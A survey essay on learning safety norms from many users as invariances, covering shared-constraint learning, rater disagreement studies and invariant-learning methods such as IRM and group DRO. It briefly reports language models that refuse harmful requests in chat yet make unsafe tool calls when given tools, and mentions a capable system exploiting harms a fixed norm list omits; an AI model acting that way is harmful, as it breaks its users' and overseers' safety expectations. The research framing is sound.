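# Safety norms as invariances across users: can shared safety criteria be learned and carried to new tasks?

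## What does it mean to treat safety norms as invariances?

A safety norm is a rule about what an agent must not do, whatever else it is trying to achieve. Designers of robots and other AI systems can usually state a goal, but they struggle to write down every rule that people take for granted. One proposed remedy is to collect behaviour or judgements from many users with different goals and learn the rules from what stays the same across them. In mathematics, an invariance is a property that stays the same under a given change. Treating safety norms as invariances means identifying them with the part of people's wishes that stays the same when their goals change.

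Suppose one user wants a household robot to serve food, another wants it to clear the table, and a third wants it to sweep the floor. None of them wants a plate broken, and none would think to mention it. The robot is then given a fourth task, putting the shopping away. The task's designer awards a point for each item on the shelf, deducts a little for each second spent, and leaves plates out of the scoring. The quickest way to a high score is to shove a stack of plates off the shelf to make room. Under the proposal, the robot would already have learned from the first three users not to do this. The example is adapted from *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023), which observes that anyone would be surprised if a friend broke plates while making toast.

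### Tasks, constraints and comparisons

Researchers usually model such a job as a Markov decision process (MDP). Its states describe where the robot, the food and the plates are, and its actions are what the robot can do (move, grip, let go). The dynamics are the rules for how actions change the state, and the reward r(s,a) is a number for taking action a in state s. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

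A constraint is a limit that a policy must respect whatever reward it is pursuing. Kim and colleagues write it as a second function, c(s,a), and require a policy's expected total of c, its safety cost, to stay at or below a tolerance δ. If the constraint is not to break plates, for example, c equals 1 when an action breaks one and 0 otherwise, and setting δ = 0 forbids any breakage.

A penalty in the reward is less strict than a constraint. Suppose the robot has ten items to shelve, and it loses 5 points for time if it works carefully and 2 if it works carelessly and breaks one plate. Careless work then scores 8 and careful work 5. A 1-point penalty for the plate still leaves careless work ahead by 7 to 5. Only a penalty above 3 points reverses the choice, and a task that rewarded speed more would need a larger one. This is one reason why Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints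 from Demonstrations*, preferred constraints. A self-driving car has to avoid collisions outright, not weigh them against other goals.

Users can reveal a constraint by demonstration, that is, by doing the job well while someone records the trajectory. The telling part is often what the demonstrator passed up. A person who carries plates two at a time, when a stack of ten would be faster, gives evidence that something rules out the stack. Preference comparisons ask less of people. The user looks at two trajectories and picks the better one, and preference learning then fits a reward to many such choices. It usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model:

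P(user prefers trajectory 1) = exp(β·u1) / [exp(β·u1) + exp(β·u2)]

Here u1 and u2 are the utilities of the two trajectories, commonly their total rewards, and β measures how closely the user's choices follow utility. At β = 0 the user picks at random.

Suppose the user who wants food served assigns a utility of 2 to a slow delivery and 3 to a fast one, and a broken plate lowers the utility by 4. If the fast delivery breaks a plate, its utility is −1, and with β = 1 the user picks the slow delivery with probability 0.95. If the user didn't care about plates, that probability would be 0.27. The difference between these two probabilities is all the evidence of the norm that a learner gets from this pair of deliveries.

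### Splitting the reward in two

Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, give the proposal its most explicit form. They write each user's reward as a sum:

r(s,a,z) = r_share(s,a) + r_user(s,a,z)

The hidden context z is an unrecorded fact about the user that shapes their choices. In the kitchen, z is the job the user wants done. The user-specific reward r_user changes with z, but the shared reward r_share does not. Lin and Brown set r_share to −K for unsafe state–action pairs, where K is a large number, and to 0 for all others. They illustrate the setting with three users who head for three different goals and all steer around the same red zone.

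The downstream task, here the shopping, has its own reward r_new, which ignores safety. The ideal policy would maximise r_new + r_share, but the learner observes only r_new and has to recover r_share from the earlier users.

The sum can be split between the shared part and each user's own part in more than one way, as Lin and Brown acknowledge. If each user loses 10 points over a broken plate, r_share can account for all 10, or for 4 with each user's own part accounting for the other 6. Both splits give the same totals and therefore the same choices, so no amount of data can favour one over the other. The split matters a good deal on the new task, because only the shared part is carried over. The formula also doesn't ensure that the shared part concerns safety. If all three users dislike noise, that dislike is shared too. Lin and Brown stipulate that the shared part is the safety penalty,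 which is an assumption about people that needs checking.

### Across users, across tasks, across wordings

"Invariance" can mean several things here. A norm is invariant across users if people with different goals all hold it. It is invariant across tasks if it still applies when the goal changes, even to one that nobody demonstrated. A system is invariant across wordings and settings if it applies the norm in the same way when someone rephrases a request or moves it from a chat window to software that can act. Having one of these properties doesn't guarantee having another. The proposal uses agreement among users as evidence that a norm will hold across tasks, but a deployed system also needs stability across wordings.

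*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies an agent that serves one human through a series of tasks. It splits the reward into a part that is the same in every task, such as courtesy to pedestrians while driving, and a part specific to the task, such as parking the car. The constant part includes both the person's safety concerns and their general tastes. For example, someone may want the radio off during every chore. That preference is invariant across tasks, but other people may not share it.

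The converse fails as well, as Lin and Brown show. If the penalty K is more than twice the length of a trajectory times the largest user-specific reward, no personal goal can outweigh it. Every user then ranks every safe trajectory above every unsafe one, and a single reward model fitted to unlimited data from the crowd does the same, so it succeeds across users. Lin and Brown then trained reward models on simulated crowds in which the majority favoured one goal and supplied ten times as much data as the others. The models still scored safe behaviour above unsafe, but they also gave too much reward to behaviour that suited the majority. Adding such a model to a new task's reward pulls the agent towards the majority's earlier goal. If most of the comparisons came from the user who wanted food served, the robot putting the shopping away would spare the plates but keep drifting towards the dining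 table.

The cleanest evidence on wording comes from robotics. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language models, which take in images and text, as judges of robot behaviour on a five-point scale. They held each of 2,390 recorded trajectories fixed and reworded only the goal, discarding any rewording that changed the meaning. When the rewording only swapped in synonyms, GPT-5.1 called the same trajectory both a failure (a score of 1 or 2) and a success (4 or 5) in 15% of cases. When the rewording turned an action into an end state, or the reverse, the figure was 30% for GPT-5.1 and 61% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The instability is not inevitable, since RoboReward-4B, a small model trained on trajectories and rewards, stayed below 9% for both kinds of rewording. *reWordBench* (2025) reports a similar weakness in the reward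 models that developers use to train language models, which rank good answers above bad ones less accurately when the text is paraphrased or otherwise transformed.

A judge can also be consistent but wrong. One that ignored plates entirely would give the same verdict however the scene was reworded, even when a plate broke and the verdict should have changed. In the robot benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave contradictory judgments on 5% of the trajectories when words were replaced with synonyms, compared with 15% for Qwen3-VL-8B, yet Claude's average score was further from the human rating (1.00 points off, against 0.89 for Qwen).

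A safety norm that holds in one setting can fail in another. In *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), Gupta, Saha and colleagues gave five open models matched versions of the same harmful requests, as plain chat and with tools for actions such as wire transfers. Of the requests a model refused in chat, between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) led to an unsafe tool call when tools were available. The 10% is less reassuring than it looks, because Command R called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe. Safety reminders in the system prompt narrowed this gap between chat and tool use in all five models but did not close it in any. These models are fairly small and none is at the frontier, but *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) reports the same gap in every frontier model tested.

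### Where the idea comes from

Amin and colleagues already had a reward component that persists across tasks. Chou and colleagues turned it into a constraint, and presented this as the "novel problem of learning a shared constraint across tasks". They objected to a penalty partly because an observer who models safety that way cannot tell whether a demonstrator's detour avoided the penalty, served the demonstrator's own goal, or did both. They therefore assumed that the learner knows each task's cost function. Any trajectory that had a lower cost than the demonstrator's and broke no known rule must then have broken an unknown one. Several algorithms now build on this inference.

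*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) took a separate approach, starting from contracts. It compared a robot rewarded for moving boxes with a worker paid by the box. If a vase is in the way, the robot knocks it over, but the worker walks around it because law and custom add implied terms to the contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that no designer can write a complete reward and that AI systems will need access to norms from outside it. They also warned that norms are "highly variable and deeply contextual". For example, breaking the vase is acceptable if the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, unless the vase is sacred to those patients.

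In 2019 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah drew on that work to argue that learning what not to do may be the most important part of the problem. He reasoned that people do not need a perfect AI system straight away, only systems that avoid mistakes bad enough to stop people from building better ones. He expected ordinary research to keep improving at teaching machines what to do, so safety work could concentrate on the prohibitions. Prohibitions may also be easier to learn than values. People find it hard to say what their values are, if they have settled ones at all, yet children pick up that they should not litter or take other people's things. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield held that following norms is necessary for alignment, while Shah suggested that it might be enough to avert catastrophe. He compared learning norms only with the ambitious project of learning everything people care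 about, and did not claim that it is easier than other safety approaches such as corrigibility, the attempt to build systems that accept correction.

Shah gave three caveats that apply to the formula above. First, norms belong to groups. A driver may not care which side of the road to use as long as everyone uses the same one, so studying only that driver's preferences would miss the rule. Second, norms change, and powerful AI may make them change faster by changing the world quickly. If the list of norms were fixed, a capable system could find the nearest harmful act that the list omits. Third, norms exclude some behaviour and permit the rest, so no single policy follows them best and there is no obvious quantity to maximise. Splitting the reward handles this third problem reasonably well, because the task's own reward can be used to rank the permitted behaviours. It doesn't address the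 other two, because r_share is a fixed function of state and action that doesn't vary by community or over time.

Later work has restored some of what the formula leaves out. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) simulates newcomers who assume that everyone else follows common norms while pursuing private desires. When others repeatedly act against their own apparent interest, a newcomer considers it more likely that a norm explains their behaviour. Each agent then maximises its own reward minus the expected penalty for breaking the norms it believes exist. These norms include duties with deadlines, such as cleaning a river within 20 steps once pollution passes 30%. A household example would be sweeping up within five minutes of breaking a plate. A penalty on single moments cannot express such a duty unless the state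 includes a record of the past.

### Three premises

The proposal works only if users already share the norm. In the formula, r_share does not depend on z, so every user puts the same penalty on the same acts. The three users in the kitchen meet this condition because the example defines them that way. Real users might agree that plates should not be damaged but disagree about whether a chip counts as damage, or whether it is acceptable to break one plate to save the dinner from burning.

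The norm must also be identifiable, meaning that an unlimited supply of the available data could single it out. Some ambiguity is harmless. Amin and colleagues proved that adding the same constant to the reward of every state changes no optimal behaviour in any task, so the constant doesn't need to be known. They also showed that a learner free to choose its tasks can find everything else quickly. It raises and lowers a known task reward until the person's choice changes, halving the remaining uncertainty each time. A robot that watches people do their usual chores cannot choose the tasks, and Kim and colleagues point out that demonstrations cannot separate two constraints that differ only in states the demonstrators never visit. Suppose none of the three users ever opened the plate cupboard. Their behaviour fits "do not break plates" and "never open the cupboard" equally well, but a robot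 following the second rule could not put the shopping away. Invariant risk minimisation tries to narrow such choices by using the differences among data sources. It looks for features on which the same predictor is optimal in every source.

The last premise is that what the robot learned transfers, keeping the safety cost low once r_new replaces the old goals. Kim and colleagues assume that the dynamics and the constraint stay the same from task to task, but a new job can break that assumption even when the other two premises hold. Suppose the three users agree about plates, and their data determine exactly how hard the robot may grip one. If their plates were stoneware and the cupboard holds thin porcelain, the robot will crack plates even while staying within the limit it learned.

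## Do users share safety norms closely enough?

Evidence on whether real people share safety norms comes mostly from chatbot studies, in which researchers ask many people to rate the safety of the same conversation or request. These studies show how often people agree on what is safe, but not how they want a robot to handle crockery.

### How far raters disagree

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents one of the largest collections of such ratings. The researchers asked 123 people in the United States to rate the same 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Each rater answered questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of policy, and a single "yes" made that rater's rating "unsafe". After the researchers dropped 19 careless raters, about 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".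 The raters' majority verdict differed from a trust-and-safety expert's on 34% of the conversations. In 30% of all conversations the expert judged the reply unsafe and the majority judged it safe, and in 4% the reverse happened.

Totals like these don't show who disagrees with whom. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Nine of the 25 White raters called this unsafe, compared with 16 of the 23 Black raters. Chance alone would produce a few gaps of that size among 350 conversations, but the history of racist violence in the United States makes it easy to believe that this one is real. Across a larger set of 1,340 conversations, with raters from India as well as the United States,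 race by itself made no clear difference to how often people said "unsafe", but combinations of traits did. For example, Homan and colleagues estimate that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe.

Ratings of how harmful a request is seem to depend far more on its content than on who rates it. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) had 100 people in the United States rate 150 requests to an AI system from 0 (benign) to 100 (maximum harm). Features of the request, such as whether it involved crime or harm to children, explained 27% of the variation in the ratings. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2%, or 7% when the analysis allowed traits to interact. This supports the premise that users share safety norms, but less strongly than it appears to, because people with the same traits can still disagree. GPT-4.1 predicted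 a person's ratings with an average error of 20 points when given that person's ratings of other requests, and 25 points when given only the crowd's averages.

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) reports a similar difference among 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Men rated chatbot answers 18% less toxic than women did. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that experts who assess AI for mental-health safety also disagree, and attributes this to their different frameworks and norms rather than their demographics.

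### Mistakes, tolerance and values

Two people can label the same reply differently because they object to different things, because one accepts more risk, or because one made a mistake. In the earlier notation, people who disagree about which acts are harmful have different cost functions c, while people who disagree only about how much risk is tolerable have the same c but different tolerances δ. Random mistakes change the labels but not c or δ.

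Noise is the least harmful source of disagreement if people make their mistakes independently. If every rater mislabels a reply 20% of the time, the majority of five raters is right 94% of the time, and adding raters brings this closer to 100%. Much apparent disagreement can also disappear when annotators review their answers. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic reasoning in online comments, annotators gave identical answers for between 34% and 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and marked the answers that were different but equally right, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, and the annotators usually accepted the other reading as valid.

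When many raters make the same mistake, recruiting more like them entrenches it rather than averaging it out. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) fitted a small set of rules to each DICES rater's labels and compared them with rules fitted to the experts' labels. Some raters had marked a reply unsafe because the user said something harmful, although the task was to judge only the chatbot. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a friendly follow-up question. The guidelines didn't settle these cases, so these raters hadn't made a mistake. They may have held different values or filled a gap in the guidelines differently. Oesterling and colleagues accept that the boundary between these two explanations is often blurry.

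Differences in tolerance don't average out either, but users can still agree on which outcomes are worse, and a learner can use that agreement. A user who accepts one broken plate a year and a user who accepts none both think two broken plates are worse than one. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) builds on this idea. It assumes that every item has a true severity, which each rater perceives and converts into a score in their own way, so one rater's 2 may mean the same as another's 4. Two measures then show how closely a rater follows that severity, using trained raters or the rest of the crowd as the reference. One checks whether items the rater scores higher are more likely to be unsafe. The other checks whether the rater scores unsafe items higher than safe ones. A rater who does badly on both is either responding to something else or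 not paying attention, rather than just being strict or lenient.

Disagreement over which acts are harmful is the most serious kind, because there may be no common rule to learn. To test their method, Oesterling and colleagues created two artificial raters, Alice, who treats content about weapons as safe, and Bob, who treats content about drugs as safe. They share no prohibition on these two topics, so a learner that keeps only shared prohibitions will permit both. A learner that averages their labels will treat each topic as half forbidden, which matches neither rater's view.

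If two people share a cost function and differ only in tolerance, the stricter one will object to everything the more lenient one objects to. In DICES, the expert was stricter than the crowd in 30% of conversations and more lenient in only 4%, which mostly fits a difference in tolerance. The lynching conversation doesn't fit, because if Black raters simply tolerated less risk, they would have objected more often across the whole set, and Homan and colleagues found no clear sign of that.

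### Countries and cultures

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, surveyed 1,500 English-speaking people born in 75 countries and recorded 8,011 of their conversations with language models. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the importance of factuality, fluency and helpfulness at 86 to 89 on average, with little spread. They rated the importance of a model reflecting their values at only 54 on average, with answers spread across the scale. Harmlessness was a common theme in the instructions participants wrote for a model, which suggests wide support for the idea, but they may not count the same things as harm.

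National averages also hide disagreement within countries. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose among answers to everyday requests. The answers differed in values, such as secular or traditional ones, and people's choices varied widely within every country. These differences were mostly about taste and outlook rather than safety, but the study also found a problem with inferring shared norms from preference data. Preference datasets usually ask people to compare answers written by language models, which tend to be similar. On average, only 15% of sets of four answers included one with traditional values. People who compare four secular answers cannot show that they disagree about religion, so a system that learns from their choices would find agreement that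 is only a product of the models' similar answers. When the researchers prompted models to write four answers with diverse values, the figure rose to 60%.

People in different countries may also share the form of a norm but not its content. *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (2026) asked people in 13 countries whether any aspect of their culture should never appear in generative AI. More than 20% said yes, and in most of the countries 30% or more did. The paper calls this a global consensus, but that overstates the agreement, since many respondents did not express this view. Religion and tradition came up in every country, while Europeans and Brazilians also often named music and art. *SafeWorld* (2024) provides a benchmark for such variation, using four types of query to test whether a model respects a country's laws (legal safety) and social norms (cultural safety).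 A developer can look up a country's laws but may find no written version of its customs.

Sometimes people share a safety norm but need different answers because their circumstances differ. The usual satay recipe is harmless to most people but dangerous to someone with a peanut allergy. Nobody disputes that a cooking assistant should avoid poisoning its user. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 language models on safety standards that depend on the user's profile and found that the models failed to act safely. Prompting them to reason step by step helped. A dataset that labels responses only "safe" or "unsafe", without recording the user's circumstances, would make such cases look like disagreements about values.

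### A small common core

Defenders of the premise can reply that nearly everyone agrees about the worst harms, even if they disagree about the rest. Some evidence supports this. Homan and colleagues found that the severity of content affected the ratings given by every racial and ethnic group, though not equally. In PluriHarms, disagreement was greatest for requests with moderate to fairly high harm.

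However, the PluriHarms data barely cover the most severe cases. Li and colleagues deliberately chose borderline requests and aimed for only 1%, or one or two of the 150, to be at the very top of the range. They also used "How do I traffic children across international borders?" to show raters what a score of 100 meant, which gave them the answer for the clearest case. A common core is plausible, but this study provides little evidence of its size.

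Limiting the proposal to the core norms also removes much of its appeal. Developers can already write down a ban on helping child traffickers. Learning norms from users was meant to catch the rules that nobody thinks to mention, many of which concern minor harms such as broken plates.

If the core contains only what everybody rejects, the most permissive user sets the standard. Suppose each person independently has a 1% chance of seeing nothing wrong with some act. The probability that 100 people all reject it is 0.99^100, or about 37%, and for 1,000 people it is about 0.004%. One careless or malicious user could remove any rule from the core. Requiring 90% agreement instead would prevent this. But someone has to choose the percentage, and the resulting norms would be those of a large majority rather than of everyone.

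### One cost function, many tolerances

If users share a cost function c and differ only in their tolerance δ, a developer could learn c from everyone and set δ separately for each user or deployment. The household robot would learn from all users that dropping plates is bad and how bad each way of carrying them is. A café with cheap plates and a museum with antique ones could then set their own limits. This keeps more of the original proposal than a small core does, because it covers minor harms as well as severe ones.

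Agreement about the order of harms still doesn't determine how much risk a learner should tolerate. Suppose three users carry plates in stacks of two, four and six. A learner that assumes every demonstration is acceptable will conclude that six is fine, so the most permissive user again sets the limit for everyone. Averaging gives a limit of four, which is too many for the user who carries two.

The approach also depends on people having the same cost function. It can handle an expert who is stricter than the crowd, but not Alice and Bob, who rank weapons and drugs in opposite orders. Adjusting δ for either of them would make the system stricter or more lenient about both topics.

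### Follow the local rule

Perhaps users share a more abstract norm, which is to follow whatever rule applies locally. The cost then becomes c(s,a,k), where k is the local rule. The function is the same for everyone, but its value changes with k. The system receives k as an input, so the learner doesn't have to guess it as it does the hidden context z.

In *Controllable Safety Alignment*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) argue for this arrangement because a single policy can't suit both a games studio that writes violent scenes and an Arab publisher that keeps alcohol out of its stories. They train a language model to follow a "safety config", a written description of what one deployment allows and forbids, and add the config to the model's standing instructions. Only authorised people may propose a config, and the model's provider reviews it before anyone uses it.

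The training data are pairs of answers to the same request under the same config, and a scoring rule decides which answer is better. The rule deducts 0.1 points for each type of risky content that the config allows, 1 point for failing to address the request, and 3 points for each type of risky content that the config forbids. The model therefore learns to use permitted content when it helps, and to refuse rather than violate the config.

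On 200 requests covering five realistic deployments, a human evaluator judged 77% of the trained model's answers both helpful and safe under the config, and 8% helpful but unsafe. For a related model given the config and five worked examples, but not this training, the figures were 64.5% and 23.5%. The hardest requests were those the config permitted only in part. The trained model gave unsafe answers to 38% of them, though there were only 21 such requests.

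Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, apply the idea to a reward model that reads the written policy along with the conversation. To teach it to respond to the policy, they keep real conversations fixed and change the rules, by adding a rule that an answer breaks, dropping a rule, or making one stricter or looser. On answers to the same 200 requests, which they kept out of its training, the model had an F1 score of 0.946, compared with 0.869 for the best existing model they tested. F1 reflects both missed violations and false alarms, and its maximum is 1.

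Jiang and colleagues also tested what happens when the local policy doesn't cover a case, using conversations that broke a single rule. The reward model marked 84% of them unsafe when the policy included that rule and about 72% when the rule was deleted. The figure fell below 14% only when the policy explicitly permitted the behaviour. The researchers describe this as a leftover bias towards common safety norms. The bias is a defect if the system should enforce only the local policy, but it is roughly the right behaviour if the system should fall back on widely shared norms wherever the policy has a gap.

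More flexibility did not always make the trained system safer. Jiang and colleagues used their reward model to train a small language model for each of the five deployments, then compared it with one trained using an ordinary Llama model as the judge. With one of their two training methods, their version was more helpful but less safe than the Llama-judged version in all five deployments. The researchers interpret this mainly as a reduction in excessive refusals, which is reasonable for a games studio but less reassuring where a breach does serious harm.

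A local rule also has to be stated in words. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues acknowledge that their framework excludes implicit cultural and social norms. That is a major limitation here, because the kitchen robot needed to learn about plates when nobody had written anything about them.

### When the majority is wrong about a minority

A norm that most people share may still wrong the people who don't share it. In DICES, 61 of the 104 raters objected to the lynching conversation, so a majority vote would mark it unsafe. But if the pool had been 90% White and 10% Black, with each group objecting at the same rate as before, only 39% would have objected and the vote would have marked it safe. Oesterling and colleagues found the same pattern more widely. Most demographic groups had rules that picked out replies the group considered unsafe but the overall majority did not. Training a system only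 on the majority's labels would leave out those objections.

They suggest adding the rules of under-represented groups to the majority's, so that an objection from any group counts. The strictest group on each topic would then set the standard, which reverses the problem of the permissive user. For Alice and Bob, this would forbid content about weapons as well as content about drugs. Adding rules also protects minorities only from harms that the majority overlooks. If the majority bans something harmless that a minority values, such as discussion of its religion, more prohibitions can't restore it.

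In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) gathered safety ratings for 1,000 image-generation prompts from a demographically varied pool. They want models that people can steer towards different and often conflicting values. Local rules are one way to do that, but a local majority can still override a local minority. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found wide variation within each country, so a national rule can override the views of many people who live under it. The review step in Controllable Safety Alignment lets a provider refuse a config that would harm a minority, but the reviewers then need a standard that doesn't come from the local majority.

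## How do invariance methods work?

An invariance method searches data from several sources, called environments, for features that have the same relation to the outcome in all of them. Statisticians developed the approach to find causes, and machine-learning researchers adapted it to build predictors that keep working when conditions change. Neither group designed it for safety norms, so it needs some adjustment before it can be applied to users.

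### Causes make stable predictors

Suppose a robot has to estimate how many plates broke on a trip across the kitchen, knowing only the height of the stack and how loud the trip was. Tall stacks cause breakages, and breakages cause noise. In a quiet kitchen, noise is the better predictor because a crash nearly always means a broken plate. If somebody turns on a radio, noise becomes a poor predictor, but a stack of ten is as likely to fall as before.

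Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, state that if a model includes all the direct causes of an outcome, the distribution of the outcome given those causes stays the same when something disturbs any variables other than the outcome. A relation that changes between environments therefore can't be the full causal one. If a relation holds in every environment studied, it is a candidate, but the environments may have been too similar to show that it changes.

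### Invariant causal prediction

Peters and colleagues turned this principle into a procedure, invariant causal prediction. A fast version of it has three steps:

1. Take every subset of the recorded variables, including the empty one, and fit a linear regression that predicts the outcome from that subset, using the data from all environments together.
2. Test whether the prediction errors have the same mean and the same variance in every environment. Reject the subset if they don't.
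3. Report only the variables that appear in every surviving subset.

Stack height and noise give four subsets to test. Suppose people in the kitchen with the radio also carry taller stacks. The empty subset fails because it predicts the same number of breakages in both kitchens. Noise alone fails because the radio adds noise without breaking anything, and height and noise together fail for the same reason. Height alone is the only subset that passes, so the procedure reports height as a cause.

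The last step makes the method cautious. If people carried equally tall stacks in both kitchens, the average number of breakages would match, the empty subset would survive, and the procedure would report nothing. It also reports nothing when there is only one environment. If each test wrongly rejects a valid subset at most 5% of the time, there is at least a 95% chance that every variable the procedure reports is a cause. This is because the true set of causes survives its own test at least 95% of the time, and when it does, any variable common to all surviving subsets must belong to it.

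Peters and colleagues tried the idea on data from gene-knockout experiments. In one case, a gene's activity varied more after researchers knocked out other genes, but its relation to a second gene's activity did not detectably change. The second gene therefore remained a plausible cause of the first gene's activity.

Invariant causal prediction is impractical for images or text, because twenty variables already give about a million subsets to test and a single pixel is rarely a cause of anything. It can also be too strict. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a system in which one variable causes the outcome, the outcome causes a second variable, and the size of the random disturbances differs between environments. A regression on the cause alone gives it a weight of 1 in every environment. A regression on both variables gives the effect a weight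 of 0.91 in one environment and 0.95 in another, which shows that the effect's weight is unstable. But invariant causal prediction would also reject the cause, because the regression's errors are more spread out in the noisier environment.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues therefore dropped the demand for equal errors and required only that the best predictor be the same in every environment. Their method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), also learns its features instead of choosing among recorded variables. It splits a predictor into two parts. A function φ turns the raw input into features, and a function w turns the features into a prediction. The risk R_e is the average error in environment e. IRM then solves this problem:

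minimise over φ and w: the sum over e of R_e(w∘φ)

subject to: in every training environment e, no other w′ gives a lower R_e(w′∘φ)

Here w∘φ means applying φ first and then w. The first line is ordinary training, which minimises the error over all the data. The second line adds the invariance by requiring that, with φ held fixed, the same w minimise the error in every environment. For common measures of error, this means that the average outcome for a given feature value must be equal in all environments where that value occurs.

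The problem has two levels, since checking any φ means solving a further minimisation in each environment. That is too slow for neural networks, so Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a practical version, IRMv1:

minimise over φ: the sum over e of { R_e(φ) + λ · [slope of R_e(w·φ) at w = 1]² }

In this version, φ produces the prediction itself, and w is a number that multiplies it. Arjovsky and colleagues fix w at 1 and measure how the risk would change if w moved slightly. A slope of zero means that scaling the predictions up or down would not help in that environment. A positive slope means the predictions are too confident there, and a negative slope means they are not confident enough. The slope is squared so that both are penalized, and λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the ordinary error. At λ = 0, the method reduces to ordinary training.

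IRM needs to know which environment each example came from. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that researchers usually destroy this information by shuffling their data. For example, the makers of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images, mixed the writers evenly between the training and test sets.

### Coloured MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on a version of MNIST built to mislead ordinary training. They gave digits 0 to 4 the label 0 and digits 5 to 9 the label 1, then flipped 25% of the labels at random. A predictor that identifies the digit's shape perfectly is therefore right 75% of the time. They also coloured each digit red or green according to its label, but made the colour disagree with the label in 20% of cases in one training environment, 10% in the other, and 90% in the test environment.

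Colour is thus a better guide than shape in both training environments but a very poor one in the test. The only clue in the training data that colour is a spurious feature is that its reliability changes from 80% to 90% between environments, while shape's stays at 75%.

| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
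| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

IRM's accuracy was about 17 points lower in training but about 50 points higher in the test, where it came within about six points of a model trained without colour. The result depended on careful tuning, though. *Fishr* (2021), which repeats the experiment, lists the settings that the IRM researchers picked from 50 random trials, including a penalty weight λ of about 91,257.

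A simplified version of the task shows what the penalty does. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) replace each image with two numbers, one for shape and one for colour, each either +1 or −1. The label is also +1 or −1, and the error is half the squared difference between prediction and label. The best prediction from shape alone is 0.5 times the shape in both environments. From colour alone, it is 0.6 times the colour in the first environment and 0.8 times the colour in the second. A learner that compromises on 0.7 is overconfident in the first environment, where the slope is +0.07, and underconfident in the second, where the slope is −0.07. The slopes for the shape predictor are both zero, so IRMv1 penalises colour but not shape.

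### Equalising the risks

Risk extrapolation reaches a similar result by comparing the risks directly. Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, propose a simple form called V-REx:

minimise over f: the sum over e of R_e(f) + β · variance of the risks across environments

Here f is the whole predictor and β is the weight on the variance. Setting β = 0 gives ordinary training. As β grows, making the risks equal matters more relative to reducing them, and training may even raise the risk in the environment where the predictor does best.

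The reason to accept this is that the differences among training environments may be larger in later ones. In the simplified task, the colour predictor has a risk of 0.185 when colour and label disagree in 10% of cases and 0.325 when they disagree in 20%. Each further 10 points of disagreement adds 0.14, so the risk reaches 1.305 in the test environment, where they disagree in 90% of cases. The shape predictor has a risk of 0.375 in all three environments. The risk of a predictor with equal risks in training does not rise this way, at least if later environments differ in the same way as the training ones.

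On the full Coloured MNIST task, V-REx scored 68.7% in the test environment, slightly above IRM. However, equal risks are a poor target when one environment is harder to predict than another. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that V-REx can't distinguish error caused by random noise from error that more training would reduce, and that it may make its predictions equally bad everywhere.

### Protecting the worst group

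Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the largest risk in any one group:

minimise over f: the maximum over e of R_e(f)

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, applied group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) to photographs of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. Most birds matched their background, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A network trained in the ordinary way was right 97% of the time on average but only 60% of the time on the worst combination of bird and background. Group DRO raised accuracy on the worst combination to 85% when combined with strong regularisation, which stops a network from memorising its training images.

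Sagawa and colleagues used the background to define their groups, so they had to know beforehand that it was misleading. If each user is a group, nobody needs to know the spurious feature beforehand, but the groups can be very small. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, notes that estimates of a small group's risk are noisy and that a model may overfit to them. A few odd answers from a user who has rated a dozen clips could then dominate training.

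Group DRO protects against any mixture of the training groups, since a model's average loss on a mixture can't exceed its loss on the worst group in it. It doesn't protect against environments outside the range of those mixtures, and its objective doesn't penalize relying on a feature that helps in every training environment.

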